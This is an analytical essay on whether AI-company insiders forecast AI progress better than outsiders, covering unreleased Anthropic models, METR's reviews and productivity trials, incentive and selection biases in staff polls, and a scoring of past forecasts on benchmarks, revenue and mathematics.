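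Shlegeris also doubts that AI companies have many technical secrets, because open-weight models, which anyone can download, aren't far behind the companies' own despite being trained with less computing power and worse data. A commenter replied that open-weight models are further behind than benchmarks suggest, because their developers concentrate on coding and similar tasks and have less incentive to keep test questions out of the training data. Shlegeris notes that these models probably learned a good deal from the output of private ones, which would also hide part of the gap in algorithms. The commenter still agreed that the companies have few secrets, and attributed their lead mainly to computing power.

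### Past leads

Shlegeris gives several examples of things insiders knew first. The last row of the table adds a model that Anthropic has not released, with dates from The Indian Express.

| What insiders knew | Company | Lead over the public |
|---|---|---|
| How capable GPT-4 was | OpenAI | About 7 months, from the end of pre-training to release |
| The reasoning method behind o1 | OpenAI | At least 10 months |
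| The Chinchilla scaling laws | OpenAI and Anthropic | Length unknown |
| More reinforcement learning on long tasks wouldn't be enough for massive gains | OpenAI | "Big", with no length given |
| How capable Mythos Preview was | Anthropic | 1 month, from internal use to published test results |
| How capable "Model 2" was | Anthropic | At least 3 months, from the end of training in July 2026 |

The reasoning method may have mattered most for forecasts. OpenAI was working on it by November 2023, under the name Q*, and released o1, which used it, in September 2024. Toby Ord credits this kind of training with much of the later progress in mathematics and coding. Forecasters who extended the older trend in mid-2024 had no good way of knowing that OpenAI already had a method that would help exceed that trend.

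According to the Chinchilla laws, which DeepMind published in 2022, developers with more computing power should increase the size of the model and the amount of training text in the same proportion. The computing power needed for training is proportional to the size of the model multiplied by the amount of text, so a hundred times as much should be used to train a model ten times as large on ten times as much text. Developers had been building models that were too large for their data, so anyone who knew the rule early could see that the same chips would soon produce better models.

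Inside information can support later dates for powerful AI as well as earlier ones. OpenAI's staff knew things about reinforcement learning that gave them reason to doubt that more training on long tasks would by itself produce enormous gains, well before the public had reason to doubt it. Outsiders could still believe in such gains, and a scenario by Josh Clymer that Shlegeris mentions partly depends on them.

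### What insiders miss

Shlegeris writes that ChatGPT's success surprised the people who built it. OpenAI had already finished pre-training GPT-4, a much better model, when ChatGPT came out in November 2022. OpenAI's staff knew more than anyone about what the technology could do, but they didn't foresee how the public would respond. This should make us more careful with insiders' forecasts of AI's economic effects than with their forecasts of test scores.

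Employees also know much less about other companies than about their own, and they mostly get hard facts about rivals no sooner than the public does. DeepSeek V3, a Chinese model, was far better than most people at American AI companies had expected. OpenAI was secretive about training models to reason, but Shlegeris has heard that it wrongly assumed its competitors already knew how. However, some companies follow rumours about their rivals closely, and he often hears good gossip about one company from friends at another.

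Companies also keep some secrets from their own staff. Shlegeris, an outside researcher, estimates that a technical employee knows more than half of what the chief executive knows and someone like him does not. The forecasts of a researcher at Anthropic and of Amodei, its chief executive, may therefore rest on quite different evidence, even though both are insiders.

Knowing only one company is less of a handicap when the news there is good, because powerful AI needs only one company to build it. Suppose five companies each have an independent 10% chance of building it by the end of 2028. The chance that at least one succeeds is

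1 − 0.9⁵ ≈ 41%.

If an employee learns that her own company's chance is 50%, the total rises to 67%, but if she learns that it has no chance, the total only falls to 34%. The companies' chances aren't independent, since they use similar methods and chips. Even so, a breakthrough at one company is stronger evidence for an early date than a disappointment there is for a late one.

### What the unreleased models added

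METR's investigation is more direct evidence of what the public was missing. According to The Indian Express, Anthropic finished training three models that it hadn't released when METR's report came out: Model 2 in July 2026, Model 3 in August or September, and Model 4 in September or October. METR also listed an unreleased model from 2022, so holding models back isn't new. Staff reported a 12-fold productivity gain with the best internal model, double what they had reported with Mythos 5 a few months earlier.

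Adding the newest models raised the estimated pace only slightly. Anthropic's document for Haiku 5.5 gave an acceleration of 1.7 times, and METR got 1.9 after including the newer unreleased models, as Infobae reports. If Anthropic's index used to rise by 15.5 points a year, a milestone 30 points away would take about 13.7 months at the lower pace and 12.2 at the higher one. That difference of about six weeks is small compared with the uncertainty in METR's estimate.

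The newer models matter more for judging whether progress had jumped once or sped up lastingly. thezvi argues that someone who saw only public models could say that Mythos Preview was a single jump and that progress was otherwise as fast as before. Suppose an index normally rises by 15 points a year. A one-off jump of 10 extra points brings that year's rise to 25, and so does a lasting increase in the pace to 25 points a year. The following year, the index rises by 15 points if the jump was a one-off and by 25 if the faster pace lasted. Anthropic's staff could see several newer models and judge which case they were in.

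Outsiders had very little evidence to work with in the spring. *Over eight months of progress in two* describes how much Anthropic's estimate of the acceleration depended on when the faster trend began. Growth had risen from 15.5 to 28.8 points a year, a factor of 1.86, if the trend began with Claude Opus 4.5, and from 15.7 to 67.4 points a year, a factor of 4.28, if it began with Opus 4.6. The higher figure comes from the two months between Opus 4.6 and Mythos Preview, when scores rose by about eight points, a gain that would previously have taken about six months. Todd noted that outside estimates put Mythos on the existing trend in Epoch's index. He thought AI had made researchers noticeably more productive, but probably not by enough to speed up progress a lot.

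The next public model, Opus 4.7, seemed to support the single jump. Anthropic put it one point above the old trend line and Mythos Preview 5.8 points above. One reader concluded that Mythos probably hadn't sped up Anthropic's research much. But Anthropic had chosen to sell a weaker model than Mythos, so Opus 4.7's score didn't show how good a model the company could build.

The forecaster Peter Wildeford, whom thezvi quotes, goes further, saying that the acceleration is visible only if we count internal models. That is too strong, because the Haiku 5.5 document had already reported 1.7 times. He also says that AI companies use their models with something like 10,000 times as much computing power as the public does. That figure is loose, but more computing power allows many more attempts, which can solve much harder problems if the answers are easy to check. So even after a model is released,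 insiders may see it do things that its customers never see.

Private estimates also took months to become public. In August, Anthropic's private risk report put the speed-up from AI at just under twofold, according to Brinsa. Outsiders learned this on 5 November, nine to fourteen weeks later, a delay close to Shlegeris's 2.5 months. They also learned that day that METR thought the models Anthropic had on 15 July, 16 weeks earlier, might already have crossed the company's early-warning threshold. Without METR's review, they might not have learned either of these things.

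thezvi wasn't surprised by the report, because people with inside information had been warning about short timelines all along. Outsiders could have learned part of what METR found simply by believing them. But a stranger can't easily tell a warning based on private data from one based on enthusiasm or a wish to impress investors, and METR's own researchers, who are much better informed than most outsiders, had expected a far smaller acceleration.

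### Why the gap may grow

Shlegeris expects the insiders' advantage to shrink at first. Competition makes companies release models soon after they finish testing them, and he doubts that OpenAI could now hold back a leading model for seven months. This would change if one company got well ahead because its AI was speeding up its research. That company would have less need to release its best model, and could use the model to build the next one while selling something weaker. Safety concerns can also increase the insiders' advantage, since OpenAI could go on using GPT-6.1 Astra internally after cancelling its release.

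The same release delay also leaves the public further behind when progress is faster. If a company starts waiting six months to release its models instead of two, the public's lag triples. If the company is also progressing twice as fast as before, those six months contain as much progress as a year used to.

Released products may also become less informative about what AI models can do. Shlegeris points out that companies increasingly sell finished applications, such as coding agents and research tools, in which customers can't see exactly what the underlying model is doing. Kinniment and colleagues found in November that the abilities relevant to AI research were getting harder to measure, even in models that anyone can use.

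### Disclosure

California's SB 53, a law on the most advanced AI models, requires companies to report every three months on the risks from models they use internally. Shlegeris presents this requirement as a weak form of transparency. The reports go to the state's Office of Emergency Services, so they don't directly help public forecasters, and a company can describe a risk without saying how fast its models are improving. Three months is also a long time at the current pace of AI development. Anthropic finished training three models between July and October, so a new model could be helping to build its successor before the office read about it.

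Testing before release gives a few outsiders an early look at new models. Before Anthropic released Claude Opus 5.5, METR (2026) had access to it for ten working days and tried it on five tasks, partly to judge whether it would dramatically speed up Anthropic's research. METR wrote a summary, Anthropic had the chance to edit it, and METR approved the final text. The summary appeared on 22 September, the day the model came out, so the tests put METR slightly ahead of the public but gave the public no early information.

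ETV Bharat quotes Sam McCandlish as saying that outsiders struggle to judge the pace because most research happens inside the leading companies. He said METR's 11-week review was separate from the embedded evaluators that Anthropic promised in September. Those evaluators could see new models much sooner than a quarterly report would reveal them, but the public would still depend on what Anthropic let the evaluators publish. thezvi wants Congress to read METR's full report and supports the journalist Kelsey Piper's suggestion to subpoena it. That would inform legislators without giving the details to other developers, provided nobody leaked them.

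### Measuring the gap

A forecasting experiment could test Shlegeris's number. Every month, employees and outsiders would predict what the best public models would score a year later, and a third party would keep the employees' answers sealed. If the outsiders' predictions in March were about as accurate as the employees' in January, that would suggest private information put the employees roughly two months ahead. To check that the employees weren't simply better forecasters, the organisers could recruit people who were about to join a company and compare their predictions before and after they started, alongside those of similar people who stayed outside.

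Companies could provide a quicker answer by publishing each model's score on a common index and the date when most of their staff first had access to it, both after a six-month delay. Anyone could then calculate how far the best private model had been ahead of the best public one. A lead that stayed between one and three months would roughly fit Shlegeris's estimate, while one that grew beyond six months would mean that public trends had become a poor guide to what the companies could do. Old dates and scores would help rivals much less than the details Anthropic cut from METR's report, because they don't reveal what caused the improvement.

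## How incentives and self-reports distort insider claims

Insiders can know more than the public and still forecast worse. They may gain from being believed, or have joined an AI company because they already expected powerful AI soon. They may absorb their colleagues' opinions, or honestly misjudge how much AI helps them. These problems have different remedies. For example, an employee who gives up her shares no longer profits when people expect powerful AI soon, but she may be just as wrong about how much AI speeds up her work.

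### Money, recruits and influence

A company preparing to sell shares benefits if buyers expect powerful AI soon. Suppose investors think an AI company will be worth $5 trillion if it builds powerful AI and $300 billion if it doesn't. They would value it at $770 billion if they gave it a 10% chance of success, and at $1.24 trillion if they gave it a 20% chance. The company can raise their estimate by those ten points without lying, by publishing its most striking results and leaving out the dull ones.

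Tom's Hardware pointed out that Anthropic published *When AI builds itself* days after filing to go public. Nobody had audited the figures, including a rise of 50 percentage points in six months, to 76%, in Claude's success rate on the company's hardest and vaguest coding tasks. An outsider would need to see the tasks to know how much that means. Anthropic was also preparing its share offering when it invited METR to study its research, so even a report that METR wrote as a warning could please investors.

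An early date helps with hiring too, because a researcher who thinks the decisive work will happen in the next two years has a reason to join now. It also gives executives more influence over policy. ETV Bharat notes that most details about the technology and its risks have come from the AI companies, which the Trump administration has encouraged to police themselves. People who oppose a slowdown also have interests. Jensen Huang, who disagreed with Amodei's call for one, runs Nvidia, and AI companies would need fewer of its chips if they slowed down.

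Insiders can have a motive to exaggerate without doing so. In February 2026, Amodei told Dwarkesh Patel that coding models were giving a total speed-up of perhaps 15 to 20%, compared with about 5% six months earlier. When Anthropic asked 16 of its staff about Claude Opus 4.6, released the same month, their median answer was that it had doubled their productivity. Amodei was describing an overall effect and the staff were describing their own work, so the figures aren't directly comparable. But if financial interest were the main distortion, it would be odd for the chief executive to give the lower figure.

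### Who joins

Selection can make a company's staff expect powerful AI early even if nobody there has private information. Suppose 2,000 of 10,000 researchers expect it by 2030, and those 2,000 are four times as likely as the others to join the company. If 10% of the others join, the company gets 800 people from each group. In a poll, half its staff would then say they expect powerful AI by 2030, although only a fifth of the field does.

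In April 2023, 23 employees of one AI safety company answered a poll about the chance that AI would cause human extinction. Their median estimate was 80%, compared with 5% or 10% in the AI Impacts surveys. The company's founder was extremely pessimistic and had started it to prepare for powerful AI arriving very soon, so the people who chose to work for him would probably have given similar answers whether or not they were right. The poll is therefore weak evidence about extinction. It was small and the company wasn't a leading AI developer, but it shows how much a workforce's opinions can differ from its field's.

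A poll like this would be more informative at a company with no such reputation. If researchers joined a sceptical employer, saw its unreleased models and then came to expect powerful AI soon, selection couldn't easily explain their change of mind.

### Programmers who thought AI had helped

The best-known evidence of honest misjudgment comes from a randomised trial METR ran from February to June 2025. It recruited 16 experienced programmers who had worked on their large open-source projects for an average of five years. Second Thoughts' *Not So Fast* describes the method. The programmers listed 246 tasks they needed to do anyway, most of which would take an hour or two, and estimated how long each would take. METR then decided at random whether they could use AI for each task. The programmers recorded their screens and reported their times.

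Before starting, the programmers in METR's study expected AI to cut the time their tasks took by 24%. Afterwards, they believed it had cut the time by 20%, but it had increased it by 19%, according to the abstract reprinted in Language Log's *The effect of AI tools on coding*. With only 16 participants, the 95% interval for the slowdown ran from 2% to 39%.

The programmers had little to gain from overrating AI, and experts outside the trial overrated it even more. Economists had predicted that it would cut the time needed by 39%, and machine-learning experts had predicted 38%. Such optimism can therefore arise without financial interest or a company's culture. METR examined 20 possible causes of the slowdown, including the projects' size and high standards, and concluded that the experiment's design was unlikely to be the main cause.

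As a measure of what AI does for programmers, the trial is now history. They mostly used Claude 3.5 and 3.7 Sonnet in a code editor called Cursor, and coding agents have since become far more capable. What may have lasted is the difficulty of judging one's own speed. Someone who believes AI has cut a task to 80% of its usual time, when it has really gone up to 119%, overestimates the speed-up by a factor of

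1.19 ÷ 0.80 ≈ 1.5.

### Newer tools and a larger survey

METR began a second trial in August 2025, with ten of the original programmers and 47 new ones (METR, 2026). They submitted more than 800 tasks. AI cut task time by an estimated 18% for the returning programmers and 4% for the new ones, but both confidence intervals included a slowdown.

METR thought these results were too low because programmers who expected AI to help them were less willing to take part. Lower pay, $50 an hour instead of $150, probably made this worse. Between 30% and 50% of those who did take part said they held back some tasks because they didn't want to do them without AI. One said he avoided submitting tasks that AI could finish in two hours but that would take him 20.

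Leaving out a few such tasks can hide most of the gain. Suppose a programmer has nine tasks that take ten hours each without AI and nine hours with it, and one that takes 20 hours without AI and two with it. Over all ten tasks, AI cuts the total time by about 25%. If he leaves the last one out of the trial, the measured saving is only 10%. Programmers who ran several agents at once also found it hard to say how long any one task had taken.

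METR (2026) also used records of seven of its own technical staff working with Claude Code in January 2026 to estimate how much longer the same tasks would have taken by hand. The estimates ranged from 1.5 to 13 times as long. The researcher who did the analysis treats these figures as a soft upper limit on the productivity gain, because people who finish a task ten times as fast with AI probably don't create ten times as much value.

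In a survey published in May 2026, METR asked 349 technical workers, including programmers, academics and company founders, how much faster AI made their tasks and how much more valuable it made their output. The median answer was three times for speed and between 1.4 and two times for value, depending on how METR asked.

A researcher can honestly give two different estimates of how much AI speeds her up, depending on whether she counts the hours her work would have taken without it or the value of that work. Suppose she works 40 hours a week. She spends 30 of them on her main project, where AI makes her 1.5 times as fast, so she does 45 hours' worth of work. In the other ten, she builds charts and small tools that would have taken 100 hours by hand but are worth only as much to her as five hours of main-project work without AI. The whole week's work would have taken 145 hours without AI,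 so she could say that she is 3.6 times as fast. But it is worth only 50 hours of main-project work, so her real gain is 1.25 times.

METR acknowledges that only about 2% of the people it emailed for the survey replied, and that enthusiasts may have been more willing to answer. It also examined the seven people who had claimed at least a tenfold gain in value on two or more questions. It could see finished work from two of them and was confident that both had overstated the gain. A third seemed to have agents doing an impressive amount of useful work, though METR suspected that he was producing more work rather than more valuable work.

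### Shared beliefs

METR's staff reported smaller gains in value than any other group in the survey. They may have been more accurate because they knew that people had overestimated AI's help in the 2025 trial. But they may also have relied too much on that result and kept their answers low even though the tools had improved. Their work may also suit AI less well. METR leans weakly towards the first explanation. The staff's later surprise at Anthropic's acceleration suggests that working among sceptics can also distort people's judgement.

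At an AI company, colleagues see the same impressive demonstrations and hear the same stories about a week's work done in an afternoon. This makes a large staff poll less informative than it looks. Statisticians can estimate how many independent opinions a group is worth from the number of people, n, and the correlation between their errors, r:

n ÷ (1 + (n − 1) × r).

If 130 colleagues' errors have a correlation of 0.3, the average of their opinions is about as reliable as the average of just over three independent opinions. The 0.3 is hypothetical, but even with a correlation of 0.1, the equivalent would be only about nine independent opinions. Asking another thousand employees would barely help, because they would mostly share the same error.

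### The fourfold claim for Mythos

Anthropic's technical document for Mythos Preview reported that staff estimated a roughly fourfold productivity gain from the model. The figure came from 130 people who answered a Slack poll. In a critique for Redwood Research, Ryan Greenblatt objected that Anthropic hadn't said what the question was, how long people had spent on it, or whether the company believed the answer.

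He lists several things "four times as productive" could mean. It could mean that AI helps as much as if everyone could do four hours of work in every hour, including meetings and thinking. It could mean that AI adds as much as making the staff four times as large, which is a weaker claim because large teams are hard to coordinate. Or it could mean that last week's work would have taken four weeks without AI, which is weaker still if much of that work was worth doing only because AI made it easy.

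Greenblatt's guess for the first meaning was about 1.55 times, or 1.75 for engineering work alone. He thought well-informed Anthropic employees' estimates were also closer to 1.5 than to four. If he became convinced that the gain was really fourfold, his median forecast for an Automated Coder would move from four years away to about 1.3 years. Most of that change would come from learning that AI was already much more capable than he had thought.

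The 2025 trial can explain only part of the disagreement. If Anthropic's staff overestimated their speed by the same factor of 1.5 as METR's programmers, a claimed fourfold gain would be about 2.7-fold, still well above Greenblatt's guess. Low-value tasks like the researcher's charts could explain much of the remaining gap. According to The Decoder, Anthropic also thinks the true gain is somewhat below fourfold and refers to METR's research.

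| Who answered | AI they were using | Gain they reported | Comparison |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 programmers, 2025 | Mostly Claude 3.5 and 3.7 Sonnet | 1.25 times as fast | METR measured 0.84 times |
| 349 technical workers, early 2026 | Various tools | 3 times as fast | The same people reported 1.4 to 2 times the value |
| 130 Anthropic staff, March 2026 | Mythos Preview | 4 times as productive | Greenblatt guessed 1.55 |
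| Anthropic staff, October 2026 | Best internal model | About 12 times as productive | METR called the polls very weak evidence |

(The first row converts a belief that tasks took 20% less time, and a measurement that they took 19% more, into speeds.)

METR discounted the October polls partly because people had put little effort into their answers, Infobae reports. Even a careful answer would be difficult by now, because staff have to compare working with AI to working without it, which they have largely stopped doing. One Anthropic employee told the company in the spring that they hadn't written any code for about five months. People who stop programming also get slower at it, which widens the gap between their speed with and without AI even if the AI hasn't improved.

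The rise from four to 12 could still reflect a real improvement. If staff exaggerated by the same proportion both times, the true gain also tripled, whatever its size. That assumes the question, the people and the effort they put into answering stayed roughly the same, and Anthropic hasn't published enough to show that they did.

### Reasons to understate

AI companies sometimes gain from making their models look weaker. A company that told regulators its models were close to automating research would invite stricter rules. Its own safety policy can create a similar incentive, because the company takes on new duties when a model crosses a threshold. Anthropic's policy treats a doubling of the pace of AI progress as "dramatic acceleration". The Mythos document argued that doubling overall progress would require about ten times the productivity gain staff had reported, while Greenblatt thinks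 a roughly fivefold gain would be enough. He therefore found one of the document's claims too high and another too reassuring.

Anthropic's February 2026 risk report shows how a survey's answer options can favour a reassuring result. Anthropic had to judge whether Claude Opus 4.6 could replace an entry-level researcher within three months, given modest improvements to the software around it. Most of the automatic tests had become too easy for the model, so Anthropic relied mainly on a survey of 16 staff. The lowest answer they could choose was "unlikely", which meant any probability below 50%. If all 16 had thought the chance was 40%, Anthropic could still have written that none of them expected the model to meet the threshold.

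METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* found other problems with the survey. Anthropic told staff at the start that the survey was one of the main inputs for ruling the company's next safety level in or out, and the table containing the crucial question referred to abilities "we don't expect to see". Five people still gave a higher answer than "unlikely" at first. Anthropic asked those five to clarify what they meant, but didn't ask the people who had given reassuring answers. METR had no reason to think that the company had pressed the five hard, though it saw only summaries of the conversations.

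Anthropic then reported that none of the five participants thought the model met the threshold. According to METR's summary of its first review, one of them had never directly answered the question, and Anthropic had counted that as a no. Partly because of these flaws, METR judged in May that the report didn't adequately support its conclusion. METR still agreed that the danger was very low, mainly because people had used Opus 4.6 for months without any credible report of it automating a dangerous field of research.

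So the same company ran one poll that probably overstated how much AI helps and another that may have understated what AI can do. Both errors could have been unintentional. People answering a quick question about productivity think of the tasks that went best, but when asked whether AI could replace a colleague, they think of everything the model still gets wrong.

As automatic tests become too easy, companies must rely more on this kind of judgement. According to Benzinga (2026), Anthropic was less confident in its August risk report than before that the speed-up was still below twofold, partly because its most concrete tests had stopped registering improvements. METR later concluded that Anthropic's July models might already have crossed an early-warning threshold, which suggests that the public account was, if anything, too cautious.

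Anthropic cut parts of METR's November report to keep information from rivals. Such secrecy also hides evidence for early arrival dates for powerful AI from the public, since the company has an honest reason to hide what is making its research faster. But outsiders can't treat a cut as a sign of a breakthrough, because a company would also have reason to hide ordinary trade secrets.

### People who leave

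Some employees resign and then give warnings that could cost them money. Daniel Kokotajlo refused to sign an agreement not to criticise OpenAI when he left in 2024, although he expected to lose shares worth most of his family's wealth as a result. OpenAI later dropped the condition. His refusal is good evidence that his predictions about powerful AI weren't meant to raise the value of those shares.

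His resignation isn't evidence that his forecasts were right. He had still chosen to work at an AI company and spent years among people who expected rapid progress, and resigning doesn't undo either influence. Leaving also doesn't make people better at judging how much AI speeds up their work. Former employees can also gain new incentives to predict early dates, which bring attention to a book, a research group or a campaign. Their private knowledge also goes out of date. If Buck Shlegeris is right that it is worth about two and a half months of foresight, most of its value for forecasting is gone about three months after they leave.

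Public resignations are also an unrepresentative sample of staff opinion. Suppose 100 of a company's 5,000 employees think disaster is close and 100 others think the subject is overblown. If ten of the first group resign in protest, the public hears ten alarming statements. The doubters have little reason to call a newspaper when they leave, and may stay because the pay is good. Ten warnings could therefore come from a company whose staff are evenly split around a moderate view.

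A former employee's account of what they saw is more useful than the date they predict for powerful AI. Other staff can confirm or deny a claim like "The model ran a week of experiments without help", and it remains informative even if the speaker is always too optimistic.

### Finding the size of each error

Researchers could measure the effect of financial interest by comparing what a company tells investors with the forecasts it uses for its own decisions. A company that publicly expects an automated researcher in 2028 but plans to hire the usual number of junior researchers that year probably doesn't believe its own date. Researchers could also ask staff for sealed forecasts before and after they sell their shares. If staff gave later dates after selling, and colleagues who kept their shares didn't, financial interest would be the likely cause.

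Comparing people's forecasts before and after they join a company, as in the experiment to test Shlegeris's number, could also measure selection if the organisers included everyone who turned down a job offer. If the forecasts of those who accept and those who decline already differ on the day of the offer, the difference can't come from anything learned on the job. If those who joined then moved to earlier dates over the following year and those who declined didn't, the cause could be either private information or their new colleagues' opinions.

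The organisers could separate those two by showing a random half of the employees their colleagues' average forecast before asking for their own. If that half gave forecasts much closer to the average than the other half did, much of the agreement inside the company would be weak evidence. Companies could reduce this influence now by collecting forecasts privately before staff discuss them.

METR proposes several ways to measure how much workers misjudge AI's benefit to them. It could run shorter and better-paid trials, so that fewer people hold back their favourite tasks, or give everyone the same fixed tasks. It also recommends asking managers, who may judge the value of people's work more soberly than the people doing it. In its survey, the median worker said they would give up 29% of a month's salary to keep AI for that month. METR puts little weight on this, because employers receive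 most of the benefit and it had to guess people's salaries. It suggests taking AI away from some respondents for a month, so that their answers have consequences. Those who lost access would also find out how much slower they were without it.

The pressure to understate would be the easiest to test. Anthropic could send half its staff the February questions with their original title and wording, and the other half a neutral version that lets them enter any percentage. Within a day or two, it would learn how much the framing had mattered.

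## Whose forecasts have come true

In October 2026, Todd, who co-founded 80,000 Hours, compared forecasts of AI progress, including his own, with what had happened over the previous 18 months. He found that almost everyone had expected slower progress than occurred. Superforecasters and the public underestimated it most, and AI experts did somewhat better. AI company leaders were the only group to overestimate progress, and they did so only slightly.

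### Forecasts that have come due

Todd joined the LEAP panel in August 2025, so many of his comparisons use its questions. The table adds two other sets of forecasts. Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* scores the forecasts from the institute's 2022 tournament, and Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* covers a survey by the website AI Digest.

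| Question | Who forecast | Forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath score, end of 2025 | AI Digest respondents | 40% | 40.7% |
| FrontierMath score, end of 2026 | Todd | 32% | 94% by September 2026 |
| LiveCodeBench Pro (hard problems), 2026 | LEAP experts | 14% | At least 33% by December 2025 |
| 80% time horizon, end of 2026 | LEAP experts; superforecasters; public | 3.4; 3.5; 3 hours | 3.1 hours by 8 May 2026 |
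| OpenAI's and Anthropic's combined annualised revenue, end of 2026 | Superforecasters | $90 billion | $100 billion by July 2026 |
| Gold-medal performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 2022 superforecasters; experts | 2.3%; 8.6% | Happened |
| AI solves a major open mathematical problem | AI researchers, December 2024 | Even odds by about 2054 | Many open problems by October 2026; Millennium Prize claim unconfirmed |

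A good median forecast turns out too low about half the time, so a single outcome above it doesn't make it a bad forecast. The problem is that so many outcomes in the table were higher than forecast, some of them a year before the forecast date.

Epoch revised FrontierMath in June 2026 to fix errors in 42% of its problems, so the score of 94% is on a slightly different test from the one people had forecast. But the best model had already reached 40% on the old version at the end of 2025, more than Todd had expected by the end of 2026.

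Sources give different scores for LiveCodeBench Pro, a set of difficult programming problems. Todd's figure is 53% by the end of 2025, while Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* gives 33% for OpenAI's GPT-5.2. A reader of that paper pointed out that the set had only 15 problems, so 33% means five correct answers. Four earlier models had each solved one, and together they had solved three, so the jump from one to five exaggerates how much was new. Even so, LEAP's median expert hadn't expected 33% until the end of 2030, and the institute concluded that this expert was "substantially underestimating" progress.

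Todd is slightly too harsh on the forecasters about the 80% time horizon. He writes that in April 2026 AI reached the three hours most of them expected. According to the Forecasting Research Institute, METR's figure for Mythos Preview was three hours and six minutes, which was above the public's forecast but just below the other two. Naam's figure of about four hours would have exceeded all three. The panelists made these forecasts when the best published figure was an hour and a half, and that figure doubled before the survey closed. The median expert also expected models not to reach eight hours until 2030. Doubling every four months would bring them to eight hours around September 2026.

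The revenue figure matches press reports. In August, Reuters put Anthropic's annualised revenue above $65 billion and The Business Times put OpenAI's above $40 billion. Revenue is also the only question on which Todd may have been too optimistic, since his median forecast for the leading companies at the end of 2026 was $225 billion. Anthropic's leaders were too cautious. According to the French site Clubic, Amodei said in May that the company had planned for tenfold growth a year, but usage and revenue grew at an annual rate of about 80-fold in the first quarter.

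### Why careful forecasters were too slow

Todd blames two mistakes for his low forecasts. In early 2025 he didn't know whether the faster trend that began in 2024 would last, so he often chose a number halfway between the old trend and the new one. He also misjudged how benchmark scores rise. They tend to follow a curve on which going from 10% to 20% is about as big a step as going from 2% to 4%, so a score that has just doubled from a low level may soon double again.

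Cotra made the first mistake too. On 14 January 2026 she forecast that the 50% time horizon would be 24 hours at the end of the year, with a 20% chance that it would exceed about 40. The best model then had a horizon of about five hours. The long-run trend pointed to slightly less than 20 hours, and she added a little in case progress had sped up. If she had simply assumed a doubling every four months since that model's release, she would have forecast about

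5 × 2^(13/4) ≈ 48 hours.

Within weeks, Claude Opus 4.6 had an estimated horizon of 12 hours. Cotra didn't trust the exact number, but the model had solved 14 of METR's 19 longest software tasks at least once. Each of these tasks would take a person more than eight hours. On 5 March she raised her forecast for the end of the year to over 100 hours.

The January forecast was clearly too low, but the new figure could be too high. The Information reported that the best models could do a week's work, or 40 hours, in early September. If that's right, doubling every 3.6 to 4 months would take them to between 80 and 90 hours by the end of December. That estimate is rough, so a final score of 100 wouldn't be surprising.

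Some forecasters avoided this error. The AI Digest respondents were almost exactly right about FrontierMath. Epoch AI found that their forecasts were close on RE-Bench, a test of machine-learning research, but too low on Cybench, a test of hacking. They were too high on SWE-bench Verified, which tests whether models can fix real software bugs, forecasting 88% when the best score was 81%. The respondents had probably followed AI more closely than most people, and they only had to forecast a year ahead.

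Experts have not always underestimated AI progress. Asterisk's *Through a Glass Darkly* compared the 32 milestones in AI Impacts' 2016 survey with what had happened by 2023 and judged the researchers "just right" overall. *Takeaways from the Metaculus AI Progress Tournament* (2023) cites an analysis of 64 earlier questions that found weak, inconclusive evidence that forecasters expected progress too soon. The consistent underestimation is recent, and forecasters who now correct for it are assuming that the trend since 2024 will continue.

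### Mathematics

AI researchers made the largest error in the table. According to Todd, the researchers in AI Impacts' December 2024 survey gave a median date of about 2054 for AI solving an open problem of the same standing as the Millennium Prize Problems, seven famous problems that each carry a $1 million prize from the Clay Mathematics Institute. LEAP's experts were closer, with a median forecast of a 60% chance that AI would solve one of the seven, or substantially help to, by 2040, as Murphy and colleagues reported. Todd gave only a 7% chance by December 2027.

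On 8 September 2026 OpenAI announced that an unreleased model had solved one of the seven, the Navier–Stokes problem, which asks whether the equations for fluid flow can break down. According to The Straits Times' *Top maths prize winners warn AI race is threat to field*, thousands of agents had worked on it for 88 hours. Hours before the announcement, Tristan Buckmaster of New York University and Levent Alpöge of Anthropic had released their own AI-assisted work on related equations. Buckmaster accused OpenAI of copying the unusual approach that he and Alpöge had spent months developing. OpenAI denied having had access to their work.

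Their quarrel over credit also affects how to score the forecasts. If people supplied the crucial idea, AI helped to solve the problem but didn't solve it alone. That would count as a success under LEAP's question, but it might not under a question about AI working by itself.

When Todd wrote on 24 October, nobody had formally validated the result, and he thought validation could take several years. The Clay institute's rules require the proof to be published and then accepted by mathematicians over at least two years, so it can't award the prize before late 2028. Until September it had recognised a solution to only one of its seven prize problems, the Poincaré conjecture. In Live Science's *'Predatory behavior'*, Jacob Tsimerman, who won a Fields Medal in 2026, treats Navier–Stokes as solved, but he works for OpenAI.

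The 2054 date looks far too late even if the proof turns out to be wrong. Understanding AI's *Mathematicians are grappling with the possibility that AI might eclipse them* reports that in May an OpenAI model disproved a conjecture by Paul Erdős that the mathematician Noga Alon called arguably the best-known problem in its field. In July, Claude Fable found a counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture in higher dimensions.

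OpenAI released hundreds more results on 6 October and warned that those without computer-checked proofs could contain errors. In Proofs and Prompts' *100+ reactions to 100+ solutions* (2026), Tim Santens wrote that he had considered one of the results, a weakened form of the Riemann hypothesis, "complete science fiction". Roman Sauer was stunned to find a trick from his own research in the solutions to two unrelated problems. He called those solutions deeply creative, although the model had borrowed the trick.

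Forecasts about mathematics can be hard to score even when the facts are clear. In January, Cotra predicted that AI wouldn't be able to get a paper into a top mathematics journal in 2026. By the summer she thought the prediction had failed, but when she checked it for Planned Obsolescence's *Hurtling through 2026* (2026), she found the result more ambiguous.

### How *AI 2027* has done

Kokotajlo's group filled *AI 2027* with numbers so that people could check it. In early 2026 the group graded its forecasts for 2025 in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* and found that measurable quantities had moved at about 65% of the predicted pace. *AI 2027* places the takeoff in 2027, between 21 and 33 months after publication. If the whole scenario ran at 65% of its predicted pace, the takeoff would start after about 32 months (21 ÷ 0.65) and end after about 51 (33 ÷ 0.65), which is from late 2027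 to the middle of 2029.

The overall figure covers large differences between individual predictions. OpenAI's annualised revenue reached about $20 billion, slightly more than the $18 billion predicted, but its valuation reached $500 billion four months later than predicted. *AI 2027* also predicted that coding agents would score 85% on SWE-bench Verified by the middle of 2025, up from 72%, but the best score was 74.5%. Flaws in the test may partly explain the shortfall, as OpenAI later found that at least 82 of the 500 problems had checks that reject correct solutions. *Checking in on AI-2027*, an outsider's assessment, was more favourable about computer use, where Claude Sonnet 4.5 came within three percentage points of the predicted score about a month late.

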